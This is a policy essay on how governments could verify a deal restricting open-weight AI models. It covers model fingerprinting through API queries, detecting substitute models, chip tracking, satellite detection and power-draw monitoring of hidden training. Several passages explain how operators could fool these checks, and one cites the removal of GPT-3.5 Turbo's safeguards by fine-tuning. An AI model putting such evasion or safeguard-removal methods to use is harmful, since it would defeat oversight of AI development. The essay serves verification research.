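Anyone can download a published model, so a government can examine its rival's open models without asking permission. If both governments had tested a model before release, each could compare the hash of the published file with the hash of the file it had tested. This check wouldn't work for closed models, because a company can change what it runs on its servers without telling anyone.

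A government could still deny responsibility for a release. If the weights of an unreleased Chinese model appeared as a torrent, researchers could probably work out who had trained it by comparing its answers with those of the developer's own service. They could not tell whether the developer, an employee or a thief had uploaded it. An agreement could address this by holding each government responsible for leaks whatever their cause, which would also give governments a reason to make developers guard their unpublished weights.

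### Testing a service by buying access

An inspector can check whether a host is selling a banned model by opening an account and asking the model questions. The host may have renamed the model, but renaming doesn't change how it answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models on OpenRouter for one-word answers, such as a random number, colour or city, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Repeating such questions reveals a recognisable pattern in each model's answers and costs about 21 cents per model.

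Bruckner's test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at one setting it rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. An inspector who compared 1,000 unrelated services with one banned model would get about 73 false matches, and would need a second test before accusing anyone. The error rate would probably be higher in practice, because the same model answers somewhat differently on different hosts. Bruckner also had to leave out models that always reason before they answer.

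The method found one model whose origin may have been disguised. A company marketed this flagship model as its own, but it was statistically indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. Bruckner cautions that such results do not prove fraud. Heavy further training can also hide where a model came from. One of Nvidia's models, which the company had built on Llama, looked more like Qwen than Llama. That matters because open models often go through many rounds of modification in different countries, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out.

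A host might also send only some requests to a banned model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that measures how unlikely each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time. It detected almost nothing in one of the other settings, where the substitute was an older version of the same model.

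*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) explains that a buyer can run these audits alone, but stronger methods need the host's help. If the host shares the random seed it used to choose each token, an inspector with the same weights can replay the answer and should get nearly the same text. In tests in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), more than 98% of tokens matched, and 300 tokens were enough to detect that a host had compressed the model to 4 bits. Inspectors can already use a simpler version on open-weight models, without a seed, by having the host's software always pick the most likely token.

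Mathematical proof would be stronger still, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23 days to prepare the proof for a 2,000-token answer and 18 days to produce it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a scheme that would work with a host's ordinary software.

These tests examine only the answers the inspector receives, so a host could pass them by serving the permitted model to strangers and the banned one to customers it trusts. Inspectors would have to buy access under other names and rely partly on tips from customers and staff.

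### Counting chips and finding data centres

An inspector cannot buy access to a model that a ministry runs for its own staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is, and that no undeclared work is running at known or hidden sites. They could do the first by rerunning samples of the declared work on computers they trust, but the second is much harder.

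One approach is to keep track of every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors count chips by their unique identifiers and compare a data centre's power use with what those chips should draw. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the locations of only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

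Satellite images can reveal large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if its operator deliberately hid it.

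These limits are more useful for an agreement about training than for one about use. Kimi K3 fits on 32 H100s, so the container could run three copies. At 40% of peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100s could generate roughly 33 trillion tokens a week from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, about 15% of OpenRouter's total traffic in late November.

Inspectors inside the building would see more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let them monitor chip use continuously at declared sites and have hardware switched off when they could not be sure what it was doing. Neither government seems likely to accept such inspections to keep a coding model off the market. Governments have refused less intrusive inspections for nuclear weapons. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*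 (2025), Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead.

### Measuring what the chips are doing

Researchers are trying to make inspection less intrusive by measuring a chip's activity without reading its data. Large training runs have a recognisable power pattern. About once a second, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Training also updates the weights, which running a finished model does not require.

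Several studies from 2026 tested whether inspectors could detect these signs when an operator tried to hide them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chips' own readings of power, temperature and activity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a sensor clamped around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor to look for activity that didn't match the work the operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data centre. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimated how much hidden computation a meter could miss.

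| Study | Best result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy in recognising training, on nine types of chip | 43–87% on the hardest disguised cases, and an operator could falsify the readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy in separating training, model use and other work | 48–88% on the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule; one chip only |
| Kimpson | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second recordings of training | One chip and a small model; needs an honest recording of normal work |
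| Kimpson and colleagues, data centre meter | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | Simulated data only; other loads with a similar rhythm also set it off |
| Kimpson and colleagues, hidden computation | Limited hidden work to 5.9% of capacity | Needs extra rights for inspectors; otherwise the limit is 116% |

Disguising training can sometimes hide it from a data centre meter. In the simulation, the best disguise escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but in small training experiments it required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to produce an equally good model.

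Kimpson's check is easier to sabotage. It sets its alarm threshold so that 5% of a recording of normal work exceeds it. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of normal work, the threshold rose so far that the check missed all the hidden training in one test and raised no false alarms that might have warned the inspector.

A power meter alone gives only a loose limit on the amount of hidden work, because the same calculation can take very different amounts of energy. In simplified form:

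hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about energy for declared work + uncertainty about cooling and idle power) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

An operator can run the declared work efficiently and use the energy saved for undeclared work. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden computation was above 100% of declared capacity because hidden work can use a faster number format. Giving inspectors extra rights, such as re-running the declared work, lowered the limit to 5.9%. If that figure held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the operator could still hide about 590 chips' worth of computation, enough to run 18 copies of Kimi K3.

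A bigger problem for an agreement on open weights is that most of this research is about detecting training, while inspectors would need to know which finished model a chip was running. Models that share a design are hard to tell apart by such measurements. Kimpson's method could in principle flag any undeclared work, but the prohibited work in his experiments was always training.

Baker and colleagues think people are the most readily available source of evidence. Governments could protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies without any new technology, though it is unclear how many violations they would uncover. Security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and power sensors all need more research, and until that is done, operators could probably get round them. Checks on a deal limited to publication and commercial service could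 therefore start with public downloads and test purchases, while checks on a ban on private use would depend mostly on informants and spies.

### Which third countries could fill the gap?

As with a national ban, the length of the delay depends on the strongest developer outside the agreement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 Epoch AI figures that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. The remaining share, roughly a tenth, is still enough to train strong models.

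The Gulf states have some of the best prospects. Three months of training on the equivalent of 87,500 H100s, which the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain may each buy, would amount at 40% of peak speed to:

87,500 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 operations

That is about 85 times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3 and exceeds the 10^26 threshold in China's draft export controls. A good model also takes an experienced team, but the Emirates have published open models since 2023, when a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon.

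The French company Mistral released Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, in December 2025. South Korea is supporting companies that build national models from scratch, and SK Telecom has made one with 519 billion parameters. India's Sarvam AI has published one with 105 billion. Size is a poor guide to quality, and none of these countries has yet matched China's influence on open models.

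Many other governments adapt foreign models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's authors. In August, CNAS (2026) found that most model projects that disclosed their starting point were fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models. Three-fifths of those foreign models were American. Meta's Llama was the most common, with Mistral's models and Google's Gemma tied for second.

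If the United States and China stopped all releases of strong models, these projects could keep the weights they already had but would get no new ones from either country. Mistral could then gain many new users, which gives France a commercial reason to stay outside such an agreement.

### Why they might refuse to join

Many governments already worry that Washington will cut off their access to AI. In February, CNAS (2026) attributed much of the interest in national AI to fears that the United States would change its rules, restrict access or use dependence as leverage. Four months later, Anthropic's two best models became unavailable overnight on Washington's orders. Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, argues that the contest over AI is now also between Washington and its allies. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt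 Chinese models uncritically replace one dependency with another. A government worried about depending on either country would want more open models from more countries.

Giving up open models would also cost a country money, because it would have to pay a foreign company for each use of a closed model or train its own. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, with AI chips available in only 30 of them. Many of the rest can run a small downloaded model on ordinary servers but could not train a large one.

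China has built the World AI Cooperation Organization around this demand. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them, and DW adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Ten founders are African and 12 are Asian, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xi Jinping warned against "new historical injustices" in AI at the conference that followed.

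Most of the named founders are more likely to host a restricted model than to train one. Russia is an exception, since its largest bank, Sber, has published open-weight models. Russia is already under heavy American sanctions, so the United States has little left to threaten it with. Brazil and Indonesia have more to lose, because the November chip rule requires exporters to have a licence to send them advanced chips.

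### Does restriction push AI use out of sight?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may move the risk elsewhere. Some people would use forbidden tools without telling their employers. Others would become more dependent on foreign clouds or turn to providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Authorities would see less of what people were doing, even if total misuse did not fall much.

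The paper also disputes how much a ban on releases would improve safety. It cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to remove the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples and for less than 20 cents. Safeguards can therefore be removed from closed models too, but OpenAI can inspect customers' training data and shut down an altered model, and nobody can do either with a downloaded file.

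Gomes's evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The smuggling shows that people evade chip controls, and the survey covered public tools rather than downloaded models. Neither shows what happens to misuse when open models become harder to get. In the British piracy cases, blocking many sites at once also reduced visits to other piracy sites, so people do not always replace the sites they lose.

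The argument is more convincing about what authorities can see, since hosts cannot report on customers who have switched to running a model themselves. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain. He proposes chips that keep secure records of large training runs, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check them. Older chips that cannot keep such records would stay in use for years. He also discusses subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which could start sooner and would give third countries something in return for restraint.

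### What held earlier control groups together?

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through CoCom, a committee that kept lists of goods its members would not freely sell to communist countries. It had no treaty, and every member had to agree to changes. American aid and fear of the Soviet Union held it together. A 1951 law let the United States cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

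Allies still refused to cooperate when they had too much to lose. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy resisted, and he lifted the sanctions within months.

Losing access to the American market was a stronger threat to individual companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom learned of the sale from an employee of a trading company involved in the deal, which supports Baker and colleagues' emphasis on whistleblowers. Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and Japan tightened its export law.

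CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and is much looser. Its 42 members include Russia, France, South Korea and India, but not China. They agree on common lists, but each government decides which exports to allow. The lists exclude software and technology in the public domain, which would probably include published weights. Gomes judges that such controls work reasonably well for goods that officials can trace, but less well for software that anyone can copy.

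The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the most encouraging precedent for cooperation between rivals, because the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. Exporters formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Members normally sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear activities. This works because few countries make the equipment and buyers get nuclear power in return for accepting inspections. But members have sometimes put their own interests first. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, and China has built reactors in Pakistan over other members' objections.

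### Could chips or market access do the same?

AI chips are more like nuclear reactors than model weights are, because few companies can make chips and inspectors can count them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests using the chip controls of the United States and its allies to encourage countries to join an international AI agency. The United States and its allies could similarly offer access to chips to countries whose companies agreed not to publish or serve certain models. This offer would have the most influence in the Gulf states, Brazil and Indonesia.

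The United States would have much less leverage over countries that help make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies produce high-bandwidth memory, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips. The three governments would expect a say in which models the group restricted, as CoCom's members had in what went on its lists.

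China would be harder to include. The Nuclear Suppliers Group can include rivals because each has something to sell and a reason to limit who gets it. The existing chip controls are aimed largely at China, so China would be helping to enforce rules that depend on a technology the US denies it. If China did join, it could attach the same conditions to Huawei's chips once it had enough to export.

Market access could influence companies with large sales in the United States or China, as it did in the Toshiba case. SK Telecom and Mistral both have foreign commercial partners they would not want to lose. Market access would matter much less to a state research institute that gives its models away.

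Third countries would probably also want a guarantee that they could keep using the best closed models, so that an order like the one in June could not cut them off again. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the United States has a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads, and needs to understand what other countries want from it. What those countries would want in return for cooperating would depend on what they had to give up. They would lose little from a narrow ban on help with biological weapons, but a ban on every leading open model would remove the starting point for much of their own work.
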